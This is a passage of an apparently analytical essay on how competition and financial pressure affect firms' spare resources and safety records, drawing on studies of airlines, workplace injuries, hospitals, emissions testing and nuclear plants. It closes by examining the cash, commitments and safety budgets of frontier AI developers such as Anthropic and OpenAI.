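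After a law passed, this return fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of the sample, where the average index was 0.479, but by only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth, where it was 0.067. Wages, input costs and overheads rose only in uncompetitive industries. Researchers commonly use overheads to measure absorbed slack, so the pattern in overheads is fairly direct evidence that competition limits this slack.

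But the laws changed managers' protection from takeovers, not the number of rivals their firms faced. The study therefore shows that competition can discipline managers when the threat of takeover weakens, but not that adding rivals removes existing slack. Giroud and Mueller thought it plausible that even competitive industries have some baseline slack.

Other researchers have since questioned whether the laws had any effect. By the mid-1980s, Delaware courts had approved the "poison pill", which lets a company issue new shares to every shareholder except the hostile buyer, making a takeover ruinously expensive. Companies that could use a pill at any time had little need for the laws. In *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014), Catan and Kahan re-examined prominent studies of the laws and argued that none of the results held up.

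Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, also found that researchers had treated years of high protection as years of low protection. Until the Supreme Court intervened in 1982, earlier laws in 38 states had given managers very strong protection. When Karpoff and Wittry re-ran tests of seven outcomes, including return on assets and overheads, and took account of the legal background, the effect of business combination laws was no longer statistically significant for four. They still thought that researchers could learn from the laws with better controls.

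Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, examined the standard statistical method for studying state antitakeover laws. Because states passed these laws in different years, the method sometimes compares newly protected companies with companies that were already protected. If the earlier law's effects are still growing, that comparison gives a misleading answer. Baker used newer methods that avoid this problem and found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on firms.

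The takeover studies are therefore much weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Baker's finding of an average effect near zero does not by itself refute Giroud and Mueller, because the laws could still have had a real effect in uncompetitive industries. But if the laws barely changed managers' security, it is hard to see why they would have lowered the return of firms in those industries by 1.5 points.

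Evidence from activist investors also suggests that competition leaves plenty of slack in firms. *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* used US factory records to follow companies after a hedge fund bought a stake and pressed for changes. Productivity typically improved within three years, and the gains were pronounced in industries with many competitors. If competition had already removed all the slack in those industries, the funds should have found little to improve. Funds probably choose companies with unusual room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence about the typical firm. Employees also worked fewer hours and their wages stagnated, though their productivity rose. The lost hours may have included both idle time and time to check equipment.

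### Less profit, more cash

Competition clearly reduces profit, which pays for much of a firm's slack. *Busted Now What?* studied laws that offer lenient treatment to cartel members who confess, which makes price-fixing risky. Sixty-three countries adopted such laws, in different years between 1993 and 2011. Firms' gross margins, the share of sales left after the direct costs of production, fell by 6 percentage points compared with firms not yet affected. The average margin was 26 percent, so a firm with sales of $100 million would have about $20 million instead of $26 million to cover everything else, including overheads and profit.

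Hoberg, Phillips and Prabhala (2014), in *Product Market Threats, Payouts, and Financial Flexibility*, found that firms facing greater threats from rivals held more cash and were less likely to pay dividends or buy back shares. They measured the threat by "fluidity", which rises when rivals change their product descriptions to resemble a company's own. For example, the fluidity of a company that sells wireless heart monitors rises when several others start using the same terms to describe their products. Unlike the Herfindahl index, fluidity can detect a new threat before any company's market share has changed.

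The increase in cash was larger for firms with less access to financial markets. This would make sense if firms were saving to respond to competitors, since a firm that can borrow easily has less need to save. *Product Market Threats and the Value of Corporate Cash Holdings* adds that a firm will attack only rivals that are shorter of money than it is. Cash may therefore prevent an attack as well as pay for the response to one.

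The link could partly reflect the kinds of firms that face such threats. In electronics, for example, product descriptions change quickly and firms hold a lot of cash for other reasons too. But the result counts against the view that competition removes every reserve.

It is less clear that these firms have more slack. If a firm saves an extra $50 million because it needs that much to survive a price war, its savings have only kept up with its needs. Its managers may also be reluctant to spend that money on a second cooling pump.

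### Stock on the shelf and stock between machines

Firms' inventories fell in the late 20th century, when many firms were adopting Japanese methods and facing more foreign competition. According to *What Actually Happened to the Inventories of American Companies*, by Chen, Frank and Wu, the median US manufacturer held 96 days of inventory in 1981 and 81 days in 2000. The same team's *US Retail and wholesale inventory performance from 1981 to 2004* (2007) found a larger fall among wholesalers, from 73 days to 49. Retailers' inventories didn't begin to fall until about 1995.

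Manufacturers cut work in process, the half-finished goods waiting between one step and the next, by about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a factory that began with 100 half-finished parts between two machines would have about 31 after 19 years. Stocks of finished goods did not decline.

Competition may help explain the difference. Customers who find a finished product out of stock can buy from a rival, but they do not see the parts waiting between two machines. Those parts allow one machine to stop without immediately stopping the next, so a factory that cuts them becomes more tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense.

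The trend alone does not show that competition was responsible. According to IndustryWeek, the researchers could only suggest reasons for it, and it was unclear whether lean management was the cause. Cheaper computers also helped firms track their stock, and manufacturers moved some of that stock to their suppliers, as Sigerstad suspected had happened in the car industry.

In Chen, Frank and Wu's study of manufacturers, shares in firms with unusually high inventories did badly over the long term, while shares in firms with slightly below-average inventories did well. Shares in firms with the lowest inventories earned only ordinary returns. An owner who cared only about the share price would therefore have had little reason to demand the lowest possible inventories.

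Marcelo Olivares and Gérard Cachon tested the effect of competition more directly in a 2009 study of more than 200 General Motors dealerships in isolated American towns. Competition could reduce a dealer's stock by taking away some of its sales, so they compared dealers with similar sales. Those with more competitors nearby kept more cars in stock. A buyer who can't find the right model at one dealership can drive to another, so this larger buffer helps a dealer keep customers.

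### Spare hospital beds

In 1980 the economist Paul Joskow published a study of spare capacity in American hospitals, meaning the beds they kept beyond their average number of patients. He found that hospitals with more competitors kept a larger reserve, and that state regulation of hospital charges reduced it.

At the time, insurers and the government mostly reimbursed hospitals for whatever their care cost. A spare bed therefore cost a hospital little, and it helped attract doctors, who brought in patients. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying a fixed price for each type of case. Hospitals then had to pay more of the cost of empty beds themselves. The same amount of competition could therefore encourage or discourage spare capacity, depending on how hospitals were paid.

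US hospitals have less spare capacity than they did before the pandemic. Richard Leuchter and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that hospitals filled about 64 percent of their beds on average in the decade before the pandemic, and about 75 percent in the year from May 2023. Occupancy rose because the number of beds with enough staff to use them fell by 16 percent, from about 802,000 to 674,000, while the number of patients hardly changed.

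The immediate problem in American hospitals was a shortage of staff. Many of the missing beds were still there but lacked nurses, so a count of physical beds would have missed most of the loss. Competition was not mainly to blame, since hospitals had been merging for years and many faced fewer rivals than before.

### Whether firms rebuilt their buffers after 2020

The shortages of 2020 to 2022 gave firms a strong reason to hold more stock. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, the sociologist Friedberg argues that managers had spent decades cutting slack as "organizational fat". In his view, the early cuts were easy and useful, but later ones removed reserves that firms needed, and managers discovered this only when the pandemic interrupted their supplies. He offers no data, so his essay is better evidence of a change in what managers said than in what they did.

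US Census Bureau figures suggest that firms rebuilt their stocks to roughly the pre-pandemic level but not much beyond it. American businesses held stock worth about 1.4 months of sales in 2019 and less than 1.3 months at the low point in 2021. The ratio was back to roughly 1.4 by 2023 and stayed close to that in 2024. Retailers' stocks fell from about 1.45 months of sales before the pandemic to about 1.1 in late 2021, and had recovered to only about 1.3 in 2024.

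These totals could hide important changes. A factory might double its stock of a cheap chip that its whole production line depends on, and the total value of its stock would barely change. Firms may also have found second suppliers, a form of redundancy that inventory figures don't include. But the totals show no lasting, general move toward larger stocks.

After the 2011 earthquake in Japan cut off many of its supplies, Toyota had suppliers hold two to six months' worth of computer chips for it, according to a 2021 Reuters report. When chips ran short early in 2021, Toyota kept its factories running while several rivals stopped production, though it had to make large cuts later that year. Ten years of competition had not forced Toyota to give up the stock, but the company was unusually profitable, and the chips cost little compared with the cars that needed them.

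### How quickly markets remove costly firms

Competition can eliminate buffers by driving out the firms that have them only if small differences in cost decide which firms survive. The evidence on productivity makes this doubtful. In a 2011 review, *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson reported that a US manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its narrow industry typically makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, equipment and materials. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India.

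Some of the gap comes from measurement problems, such as differences in prices or workers' skills. Still, if a plant can survive while making half as much as a competitor from the same inputs, a spare crew that adds 1 percent to its costs is unlikely to put it out of business.

Plants do close, but slowly. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, about 9 percent of plants left their company each year, including those it sold. Even if all of them had closed, half of any group of plants would still have been running after seven years.

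Competition seems to remove the worst performers. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which is so expensive to transport that plants compete only with others nearby. Where customers were close together and could easily switch suppliers, productivity varied less between plants, and the least productive plants did better than their counterparts elsewhere. This fits the theory that competition sets a minimum level of productivity. But a plant can meet that minimum and still keep a buffer if it is efficient in other ways.

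Owners can force a firm to cut its buffers much sooner than markets would. If a firm earns 3 percent on its sales and a spare crew costs 1 percent of sales, cutting the crew raises profit by a third. An investor comparing the firm with its rivals may demand this cut long before the cost of the crew threatens the firm's survival. Sigerstad lists three sources of such pressure: rivals' responses, investors who compare returns, and buyers who want control of unused assets.

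Managers can sometimes resist the pressure to cut buffers. Sigerstad mentions an organization that added staff in lean times because it feared it couldn't hire them later. Another ordered equipment it didn't yet need, even though its industry was doing badly. So competition probably puts pressure on most buffers but doesn't determine which ones a firm gives up.

### Does competition change the mix of buffers?

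The evidence supports only part of the idea that competition increases firms' cash while reducing their time, staff and spare capacity. Hoberg and colleagues' findings fit the prediction about cash. The fall in work in process fits the prediction about internal buffers, though competition may not have caused it. The dealerships and Joskow's hospitals do not fit the idea, because the dealerships kept more stock and the hospitals kept more beds when they had more competitors.

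A better guess may be that competition preserves the buffers that help a firm win customers or fight rivals, and puts the others at risk. A car on the lot or a free bed can win a customer today, but few customers choose a chemical company because it has a spare maintenance fitter. If this is right, safety buffers would be especially vulnerable, except where customers can see them or a regulator requires them. The guess fits the studies of cash, stock and beds, but it was made after their results were known, so they can't be used to test it.

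A proper test would track several buffers in the same firms before and after a change in competition that the firms did not cause, such as a tariff cut. It would measure cash, finished goods, staff on each shift and overdue maintenance, and separate the effect of the firms' debt from that of the number of rivals. If cash and finished goods held steady while maintenance fell behind, the guess that competition erodes some buffers more than others would look much stronger. If all the buffers shrank together, the older view that competition removes slack in general would be closer to right.

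American nursing homes might be a practical place to start. Medicare collects their daily staffing hours and yearly accounts, including cash and debts, and local competitors open and close often enough to allow comparisons. Researchers could see whether a home with a new rival nearby saves more money, keeps more beds free, or puts fewer nurses on the night shift.

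## Do firms under financial or competitive pressure have more accidents?

Cutting a spare maintenance crew doesn't necessarily make a firm more dangerous, because the crew may have had little to do. Researchers have tested whether pressure leads to more accidents by comparing firms' accident records with their finances and with the number of their competitors. The evidence that a shortage of money harms safety is fairly consistent, but competition has made some industries more dangerous and others apparently safer.

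### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She asked whether an airline had more accidents in the year after its operating margin fell. The margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses, before interest and tax. An accident was any event that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Her equation was

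expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

where exp is the exponential function. The other factors include the average length of the airline's flights, its experience, and the year, since flying became much safer over the period. She estimated *b* at −0.97. If an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, which is one standard deviation in her sample, its expected accidents would fall by about 7 percent. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is only about 1.8 times its standard error, slightly short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

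Accidents cost money, so they might cause low profits rather than result from them, but Rose used the previous year's profit, which makes this unlikely. Good management might also make an airline both profitable and safe. When Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in management, the link between low profits and accidents became stronger and the estimate more precise. A change in management that improved both profit and safety could still produce this result, but the result is good evidence that profit itself affects safety.

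The link was strongest among the 15 smallest airlines, where each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. Among the six largest, Rose found no clear effect. Large airlines can probably borrow more easily in a bad year, and the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely, which might explain the difference. But accidents were too rare for her to establish that the difference was real.

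Rose therefore also examined incidents, hazardous events that end without serious harm, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents at small airlines, but about 1 percent more at large ones. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so these figures partly reflect how willing they were to report them. More working capital, a common measure of unabsorbed slack, was associated with fewer reported incidents at medium-sized airlines but more at small and large ones. Rose found this difficult to interpret, and it is another reason not to treat a firm's liquid reserves as a measure of its safety.

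Later studies differ on the shape of the relationship. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer run of data from after deregulation in 1978 and again found that low profits went with more accidents. But according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen's study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10 percent that an airline's performance departed from its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7 percent lower.

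Madsen's result makes sense if airlines take risks mainly when a small saving would let them reach a profit goal. An airline just short of its goal might reach it by postponing some maintenance, while one far below can't and one far above doesn't need to. Rose's equation assumed that profit has the same effect at every level, so it could not have revealed this pattern. Both results could be right, because an airline that has lost money for years probably has a modest goal and may be close to it.

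### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane accidents, so researchers can study them in more detail. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. The workplaces belonged to 2,251 listed firms and recorded about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

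Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, or one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so the result can't simply reflect dangerous factories owning heavy machinery to borrow against. Injuries did not predict a firm's later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

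Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Safety was therefore related to potential slack (room to borrow) but not clearly to unabsorbed slack (cash on hand).

Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons largely unrelated to safety. A 2004 law let American firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. During the financial crisis, some firms had large debts due just as lenders stopped lending. Changes in the oil price made some companies richer or poorer, which affected even their non-oil factories. In each case, workplaces had fewer injuries when their owners had more money.

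From these events, Cohn and Wardlaw calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8 to 12 percent. They scaled this estimate up from smaller observed changes. After the tax law, for example, firms with foreign profits received a windfall of about 28 percent of a standard deviation, and injuries at their workplaces fell by about 2.4 percent relative to similar workplaces.

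Some of these comparisons are weak. The oil comparison covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 oil companies, and the firms with debts due in the crisis had different injury trends even before it. Still, the three events affected different firms, and unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced the same result each time.

Filer and Golbe (2003) had earlier found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations, which would fit Jensen's view that debt disciplines managers. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that that study's sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking any rule.

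Debt may do more harm when lenders start to influence the firm's decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines firms that broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders power to intervene. Safety got worse for ordinary employees after these breaches, and the paper attributes this to the lenders' pressure to cut costs.

A shortage of money seems to harm customers too. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Firms with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls. Recalls depend partly on a firm's willingness to admit a fault, so if firms short of money put them off, the true effect on safety is larger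 than these comparisons suggest.

### Earnings targets and high prices

A firm can be under pressure without being short of money. Stock analysts forecast listed firms' earnings, and missing a forecast even slightly can sharply lower a firm's share price. EBay's shares fell 22 percent when it missed one by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these were the most likely to have strained to reach it.

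UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes Caskey and Ozel's study of 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, which used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records. The median injury rate was about 1 employee in 24 at firms that just made their earnings forecasts and 1 in 27 at the others. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was 5 to 15 percent higher at firms that just made their forecasts. Their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives roughly 12 percent.

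Injuries rose most at these firms when each employee produced more or when the firm cut spending that managers could easily postpone. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel could only infer that it was among the cuts. It's also possible that firms that barely meet their forecasts have unusually demanding managers, who push their staff hard whether or not a forecast is at risk. But the pattern resembles what Madsen found at airlines, where accidents were most likely when the airline was close to a target.

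Attention from investors isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where governance was weak. Analysts may discourage firms from neglecting safety by asking about it, but their earnings forecasts may also give managers a reason to neglect it.

Metal mines let researchers separate the effects of a shortage of money from those of pressure to produce, because no single mine controls world metal prices. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that when prices rose, American mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. A shortage of money can't explain this, because the mines were earning more. But each hour stopped for maintenance also lost more revenue. When an event increased a mine's cash flow and nothing else, injuries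 fell. Having more money therefore went with better safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw found, but in a boom the incentive to produce more outweighed that benefit.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition did the clearest harm in car emissions testing, where customers preferred lenient tests. New York State relies on private garages to do the testing. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Mechanics can pass a dirty car by, for example, testing a cleaner one in its place.

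*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. Pass rates rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to respond to competition by being lenient.

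Bennett and colleagues tested whether garages with many competitors simply saw cleaner cars. They used a break in the testing rules that made results easier to manipulate for some cars than for others. Competition increased leniency most for the cars with the easiest results to manipulate, which is hard to explain by differences in the cars.

Like the General Motors dealers, garages with more rivals gave customers more of what they wanted. But the garages' customers wanted their cars to pass the emissions test, and it was other people who breathed the exhaust. Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

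### Why English hospitals gave opposite results

The English health service introduced competition twice, under different rules. From 1991, hospitals set their own prices and competed for annual contracts. Buyers could compare prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of treatment. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that where competition was stronger, more heart-attack patients died but waiting times fell. They concluded that hospitals had neglected the parts of care that buyers couldn't see.

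The study used changes in government policy. According to the 2003 version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and Quality*, the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. That version's measures of competition were all based on the number of other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. The researchers could therefore check whether hospitals with many rivals got worse while the government promoted competition and recovered after it stopped. The harm may not have been large, since *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) estimated only a small effect for 1995 to 1998.

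In 2006 the government let patients choose a hospital for planned treatment and paid hospitals a fixed price for each patient they attracted. Zack Cooper and colleagues reported in 2011 that heart-attack deaths then fell faster in more competitive areas. *Death by Market Power*, which Carol Propper co-wrote, also concluded that competition saved lives without raising costs. It estimated that a modest increase in market concentration was associated with a heart-attack death rate about 2.5 percent higher.

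Fixed prices could explain the reversal. Suppose an operation costs a hospital £4,000 and the government pays £5,000. If the hospital spends £500,000 on better nursing and attracts 1,000 extra patients, it makes £1 million on their operations and gains £500,000 overall. If hospitals instead set their own prices and buyers can't judge the nursing, a hospital with 10,000 patients would have to charge £50 more per patient to pay for the nursing, and would risk losing its contracts to a cheaper rival.

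This explanation fits the results but isn't the only one. Health spending grew much faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so hospitals also had more money to compete with. Heart-attack patients usually go to the nearest suitable hospital, which makes their death rate a fairer measure because good hospitals don't attract the sickest patients. But it also means that hospitals weren't competing for heart-attack patients, so any benefit to these patients must have come indirectly, perhaps from better management of the whole hospital. In a review of the evidence for the medical journal *BMJ*, Bevan and Skellern questioned whether it supported the government's later plans to extend competition.

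### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

The strongest evidence that competition does not erode safety comes from American nuclear power. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities that charged regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the others before and after the sales and found that safety had improved at the sold reactors.

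Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. These events are rare, so the individual estimates are imprecise, but the results held up under several methods. Davis and Wolfram found that the sales increased output by more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the declines didn't come from running the reactors less.

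Hausman thinks the new owners managed and maintained the plants better because outages had become so expensive. Once built, a reactor costs little to run, so nearly every hour it runs is very profitable. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses about $22 million if it shuts for a month. Under the old rules, a utility lost less from an outage because it could recover its costs through regulated prices.

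Profitable hours seem to have made reactors safer but metal mines more dangerous. The reason may be that reactor failures stop production for much longer. Let *v* be the profit from an hour of production. Suppose a safety check stops work for *t* hours and costs *c*. With probability *p*, it prevents a failure that would have stopped work for *T* hours. Then

owner's average gain from the check = *v* × (*pT* − *t*) − *c*

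Suppose a reactor check takes 10 hours and has a 1 in 20 chance of preventing a 720-hour shutdown. It saves 36 hours on average, so the owner gains more from the check when each hour of operation is worth more. Suppose instead that a mine check takes two hours and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an injury that would stop work for eight hours. It saves less than five minutes on average, so the owner has more reason to skip it when prices are high, unless the firm must pay heavily for the injury itself.

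Reactor shutdowns are long partly because the regulator can keep an unsafe plant closed. Hausman warns that the result might not hold if regulation became less strict. It might also not hold at a plant about to close, since its owner has few future profits to protect.

The sold reactors faced competition but were very profitable, because the fossil-fuel plants they competed with cost far more to run. The study is therefore good evidence that reactors can be safe under competition when their owners have enough money, but not that an owner close to bankruptcy would be equally careful. The sales also changed the owners and the pricing rules at the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from more skilled operators.

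### Four conditions that seem to matter

Competition appears to harm safety less when buyers can see how safe a firm is, when a failure is costly to the firm itself, when a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and when failures are frequent enough to learn from.

| Setting | What buyers could judge | What poor safety cost the firm | Safety where rivalry was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages | The test result, and they wanted a pass | Little, unless the state caught it | Worse |
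| English hospitals, 1990s | Mainly price and waiting times | Probably few contracts | Worse |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | More about quality, with prices fixed | Patients and the payments they brought | Better |
| US nuclear plants | Mainly the price of power | Weeks of lost profit | Better |

Letting buyers see how safe a firm is helps only if they want safety. The garages' customers knew what kind of test they were getting, but competition still made the tests worse. Large government customers often check bidders' safety records, and Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries at firms that relied on government contracts.

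There is also contrasting evidence on private equity and safety. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which workplace safety improved during the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies, even though such purchases usually add debt. One suggested reason is that the new owners wanted a clean record to show future investors. But Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) estimated that private-equity ownership of American nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 11 percent. Families find it hard to judge nursing care before choosing a home, so an owner can cut staff without immediately losing customers.

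The reactors show that a firm that pays for its own failures can have a strong reason to be safe, even if its customers know nothing about its safety. Caskey and Ozel found the same effect on a smaller scale. Among firms under earnings pressure, injury rates were 4.8 percent lower in states with high workers' compensation premiums. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury costs a firm about $99,000 through higher wages, lost productivity and other effects, although they advise taking the figure "with a grain of salt". If it is roughly right, some firms that cut safety to save money lose more from injuries than they save.

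A minimum standard limits firms' choice about safety. Rose suggested that closer supervision might explain why the largest airlines' safety varied less with their profits. Unions can also limit this choice. Among firms under earnings pressure, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong. But a minimum standard works only if somebody enforces it. New York's garages had to follow strict testing procedures, but this did not prevent leniency.

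Whether the frequency of failures matters is harder to test, because researchers can only study failures that happen often enough to count. The argument that it matters is mainly about feedback. A workplace with 350 employees and an average injury rate has about 14 injuries a year, so its managers would soon notice if the number doubled. NASA's managers, by contrast, saw foam fall off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades before it destroyed a shuttle.

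Four settings are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions. The hospital reforms, for instance, changed prices and patients' information together, so they can't show which mattered more. Caskey and Ozel's comparison within one group of firms is better evidence, but it concerns pressure from investors rather than rivals.

### From small accidents to disasters

Even large studies include few disasters. Rose's 30 years of airline data contained roughly 980 accidents, of which about 120 were fatal. Her estimate of profit's effect was larger for fatal accidents than for accidents in general, but much less precise.

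If pressure raises the accident rate by 10 percent, a study comparing equally large groups of firms with and without pressure needs about 840 accidents in the group without pressure to distinguish the effect from chance. If that group has *n* accidents, the other should have about 1.1*n*. The difference is 0.1*n*, and its standard deviation from chance alone is about √(2.1*n*). The difference is twice its standard deviation when *n* is about 840.

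Suppose a reactor has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and each group contains 50 reactors. Each group would then have about one accident every 200 years on average, and the researcher would need 168,000 years to detect the 10 percent increase. Even if pressure doubled the accident rate, the researcher would need about 2,400 years to detect the difference.

Researchers therefore have to study smaller events and assume that they have the same causes as disasters. That assumption is reasonable for many airline accidents, since the same mechanical failure can end in a damaged aircraft or a crash. It is less reasonable for a refinery, where preventing falls and cut hands does little to prevent an explosion. After the Texas City disaster, a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe.

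Small events are more informative when they are the first step toward a disaster. Hausman's unplanned power changes are an example. In a plant with several layers of protection,

rate of disasters = rate of initiating events × chance that every protection then fails

Suppose a new owner reduces initiating events by 20 percent but neglects the standby equipment, doubling the chance that all the protections fail together. The plant's visible record improves even though the risk of a disaster rises by 60 percent (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). An owner has a commercial reason to prevent unplanned power changes, which interrupt sales, but a standby pump earns nothing until an emergency. Hausman's data on enforcement actions should reflect some such neglect, but only if inspectors find it.

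Firms also have weaker incentives to prevent disasters than ordinary accidents because buyers know less about the risk, managers get less feedback, and the law may limit how much the firm has to pay. Evidence that pressure increases ordinary accidents is therefore a reason to worry about disasters too, even though nobody can measure the size of the effect. Hausman's good results are less reassuring about meltdowns than about outages, because a meltdown could cost the public far more than it costs the owner.

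## How much spare money, computing power and time frontier AI developers have

Firms that are short of money tend to be less safe, but having plenty of it may not be enough to protect the leading AI developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But it had also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power. Its safety teams can use only what remains after such promises, and more money may not get them what they lack.

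### Revenue and losses

OpenAI and Anthropic have no profitable parent company, so they depend on customers, investors and lenders for money. Their finances differed sharply in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Computing plans | $856 billion planned | Most of $895 billion committed |
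| Latest sale of shares | $20 billion round, still open in December | More than $100 billion raised in November |

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, on revenue of about $35 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The $45 billion is roughly 80 percent above its earlier forecast for 2026. OpenAI's planned spending on compute has also grown, from the $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

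Net losses are a poor guide to the financial position of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first half of 2026 it reported a loss of $80 billion while taking in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that most of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Zitron (2026) obtained audited accounts showing that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the loss as $21 billion, which is spending minus revenue and is probably more useful here.

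### Why promised money isn't slack

In Cyert and March's terms, data centre owners belong to Anthropic's coalition, and because they have contracts, the money it owes them is a necessary payment, not slack. Tully counts $630 billion of computing agreements, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent by value, even if it never uses the capacity. Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026) reports that about $448 billion of Anthropic's total commitments fall due before the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside its total commitments.

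Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, until the end of 2030.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash, investments and credit in September | 147 |
| Raised by selling shares in November | 100 |
| Revenue | 289 |
| Commitments falling due | −448 |
| Other costs, at $5.7 billion a quarter | −97 |
| Left over | −9 |

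On these assumptions, Anthropic has no slack. If its average revenue were twice as high and its other costs stayed the same, it would have $280 billion to spare. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic pays staff partly in shares, would have to repay any credit it used, and may need more computing power than it has ordered. But it shows that most of the company's slack depends on forecast revenue. A current ratio wouldn't reflect this, because accountants generally don't count purchases a firm has committed to but not yet received as current liabilities.

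The forecast may well come true. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Most of its customers pay for what they use and could leave, while its suppliers are guaranteed payment.

Some of Anthropic's safety spending may also be required. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. If the trustees would replace directors who cut safety work, the money for that work is a required expense, not slack. But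 the legal duty doesn't set an amount, so the trustees would have to decide how much is enough.

### What falling share prices do to potential slack

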